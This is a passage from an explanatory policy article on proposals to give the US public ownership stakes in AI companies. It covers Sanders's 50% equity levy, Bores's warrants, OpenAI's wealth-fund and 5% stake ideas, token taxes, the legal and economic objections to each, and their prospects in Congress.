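A commission of seven people would vote the fund's shares and place its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' solvency. Their board representatives could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

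Sanders's fund would have half the votes, enough to block almost anything and, since many other shareholders don't vote, to win most contests. It would also receive half of each class of shares, which, read literally, would require Anthropic to issue duplicates of the special shares held by its trust and founders. The fund would therefore have real power at Anthropic, unlike citizens who held ordinary shares.

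The commission could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies, a rule aimed at the common-ownership problem. It would also have to publish its votes at least every three months.

### Would a levy survive in court?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect investors to argue that a levy is a taking of property rather than a tax. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Judges have sometimes distinguished a tax from a taking by whether the government demands something interchangeable, such as money, or a particular asset.

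The professors reply that investors often treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, and that issuing new shares dilutes existing ones without confiscating them. They also cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision upholding a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells. But they acknowledge that no court has decided whether listed shares are interchangeable enough. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, whose shares have no public market price, and a 50% levy would probably face a harder challenge than a 5% one.

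Opponents could also argue that the levy is a direct tax on property, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population. That would make the levy unworkable, because a state with few AI investors would owe as much per person as California. A token tax paid in cash would be less likely to face either challenge, and buying shares from willing sellers would not take anyone's property.

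### The effect on investment

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that a levy would make AI less attractive to investors, but they think the potential profits would keep many interested. They also worry more about the harm AI is already doing than about slower progress. In principle, a one-time levy takes part of a company's existing value without reducing the reward for new projects, as long as investors believe it won't happen again.

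Sanders's bill would keep taxing new investment. Suppose the $1 trillion company has paid the levy, so the fund and the private owners each hold shares worth $500 billion. The company now sells $100 billion of new shares to pay for data centres, and must give the fund an equal number. If the data centres are worth what they cost, the company is worth $1.1 trillion. The fund owns half of it, or $550 billion, and the new investors own $100 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $450 billion, $50 billion less than before.

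They would break even only if the $100 billion of data centres added $200 billion to the company's value. Many worthwhile projects would add less than twice their cost, although the company could borrow the money instead. Giving shares to employees would trigger the same charge. Sanders may not mind slower investment, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, also objects that government directors would have perverse incentives. For example, a director with a duty to protect jobs might oppose a product because it worked well enough to replace workers.

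### Is it nationalisation?

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has warned about nationalisation. The word describes Sanders's bill fairly well, since officials would have half the votes and could put public goals ahead of profit, but it describes a 5% levy much less well, especially if citizens held the shares.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute thinks the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," he writes, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. DeHaven also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds invest money from resources the governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies in the bill that AI is itself a public resource because its value comes from humanity's collective intelligence.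 That is a moral claim about who deserves the profits, with no legal basis comparable to Norway's ownership of the oil under its seabed.

### Warrants as insurance

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April 2026 while running for Congress. The government would pay people if AI displaced workers on a large scale. It would raise the money from a modest tax on tokens, stakes in leading AI developers, and tax changes that make replacing workers less attractive, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

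The stakes would be warrants to buy shares at well above the current price. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores compares the scheme to fire insurance. Payments would start after a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or a rapid rise in productivity without matching job growth. The money would go to direct payments, training and education, and the public bodies needed to govern AI safely. Bores does not specify a price for the warrants or the size of the stakes. Warrants normally carry no votes, so the public would have no say in the companies unless the government used them to buy shares.

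The warrants could expire worthless. Bores would find that acceptable, just as a homeowner doesn't mind never needing their fire insurance. It would be a bigger problem if the warrants were worthless when people needed them. That would happen if developers competed away their profits, as in one version of the claims handler's example, although the token tax would still raise some money. The warrants could also pay out when nobody had lost a job, if AI companies grew rich by helping people do their work.

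Bores argues that it will be much harder to demand stakes once the companies are rich, and Anthropic's rise supports him. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and at about $2.2 trillion in early December. If the government had obtained warrants in February to buy 5% of the company at twice the price investors were then paying, they would now be worth at least $70 billion, ignoring any shares issued since. Warrants issued now to buy shares at twice today's price would pay off only if Anthropic became worth more than $4.4 trillion.

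The government has made money this way before. In 1980 it guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy, and received warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each. Chrysler recovered, and the Treasury sold the warrants for $311 million in 1983. But Chrysler badly needed help, whereas AI companies that can raise money elsewhere would have little reason to give the government warrants unless Congress required it.

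### Gifts and deals

In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI. The fund would hold a broader portfolio than Bridgewater's, investing in both AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI proposed only that policymakers and AI companies work out together how to start it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and it doesn't specify the size of the stake or who would vote the shares.

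According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once made a more specific proposal: a yearly tax of 2.5% of the market value of companies above a certain size, payable in shares. A fund that kept all those shares would own about 22% of each company after ten years.

By the summer of 2026, Altman was discussing a voluntary contribution. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered reports that the company might give up 5% of its shares. At OpenAI's spring valuation of $850 billion, that would be worth about $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American. Altman wanted other AI companies to do the same. The Fulcrum estimates that 5% stakes from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would be worth around $800 billion. That would be about $2,350 a person, which is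 more than Bridgewater's plan would provide, and it would not require a token tax.

However, each company would have to agree. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was sitting out the idea of donating shares. Companies could also offer non-voting shares or ask for lighter regulation in return. Elon Musk set all the terms when he promised SpaceX shares to children with Trump Accounts. The commentary *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that 5% is far too little if AI does the damage its makers predict, and that the offer is meant to prevent a backlash and please the Trump administration. A writer for Tech Policy Press dismissed OpenAI's April paper as a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy.

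A small voluntary stake could still be worth having. It would cost taxpayers nothing, avoid years of lawsuits and leave Congress free to impose a levy later. But a company might use its gift to argue against that levy.

President Trump raised the idea of public stakes on 5 June, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called it "a partnership with the American public" and promised to look into it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Two weeks later, the White House had not explained how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the shares, according to Fortune (2026). The stakes his administration took earlier in Intel and other companies suggest that he might negotiate with one company at a time. A company that depends on the government for contracts and permits might not feel free to refuse.

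Trump's officials disagree about who should hold the shares. Fortune cites reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, would put the shares towards Trump Accounts for children. Vice President JD Vance prefers what he calls "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Bessent's idea is closest to Bridgewater's because the benefits would go into personal accounts, but adults would get nothing under his version.

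### The case against any special tax on AI

A Tax Foundation author writing in Fortune (2026) opposes taxing tokens or computing power, whatever the money is for. The Tax Foundation is a think tank that favours broad taxes with few exceptions. The author argues that the United States relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods early in the Industrial Revolution because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries. New technology later made it practical to tax income and consumption much more widely. In the author's view, a tax on tokens would reverse that progress and penalise businesses for adopting a new technology.

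Economic theory gives this argument some support. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971), Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, governments should not tax the goods and services businesses use in production. A 35% tax might lead an insurer to have clerks do work that AI could do for less, making the economy a little poorer. The government could instead let the insurer use AI and tax the resulting income or spending.

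One condition is that the government can use other taxes to compensate the people who lose. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning studied what happens when it can't in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022). They found a case for taxing robots to protect workers whose wages fall because of them, but estimated the best rate at only 1% to 3.7%. AI may affect many more jobs than industrial robots did, which could justify a higher rate, but 35% is far above that range.

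Bridgewater replies that AI already has a tax advantage over employees. That is a reason to tax the two more equally, but it doesn't show that 35% is the right rate, since employers and employees together pay about 15% in payroll tax on most wages. Congress could also narrow the gap by cutting payroll taxes and replacing the lost revenue with a broader tax.

These objections also apply to Bores's and Casar's token taxes, though their rates would be lower. They apply less to a one-time equity levy, which would not raise the price of using a model.

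### Prospects in December 2026

Sanders's bill, S. 4825, had no cosponsors when he introduced it. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it as in committee in mid-August. Casar's jobs bill has not become law either. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

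The midterm elections of 3 November chose the members of Congress who would consider any new versions, but Trump remains president until January 2029. He could veto a levy or a token tax, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Either tax would therefore need his agreement or many Republican votes.

If Trump agreed, a token tax might be easier to pass than Sanders's bill. The Senate can approve some tax and spending measures by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome opponents' delaying tactics. A 35% tax and money to buy shares could probably pass by a simple majority, but rules that split up companies and change their directors' duties probably could not.

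A deal with the companies would not need a new tax, but Trump would still need Congress to set up a permanent fund. DeHaven points out that a president cannot create one by executive order.

It is hard to tell which version voters would prefer. The 2025 survey covered public jobs and monthly payments but not shares. Support for a public stake in general would also be little evidence of support for Bridgewater's plan unless people knew that a 35% tax would pay for it.

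No member of Congress is known to have adopted Bridgewater's plan as of early December 2026. The plan would impose a new tax, which most Republicans would dislike, and pay AI companies' shareholders the full market price, which Sanders and his allies want to avoid. Its most likely supporters in the administration are officials such as Bessent who want people to have shares in their own accounts, but these officials are looking at ways to get the shares from the companies without buying them.
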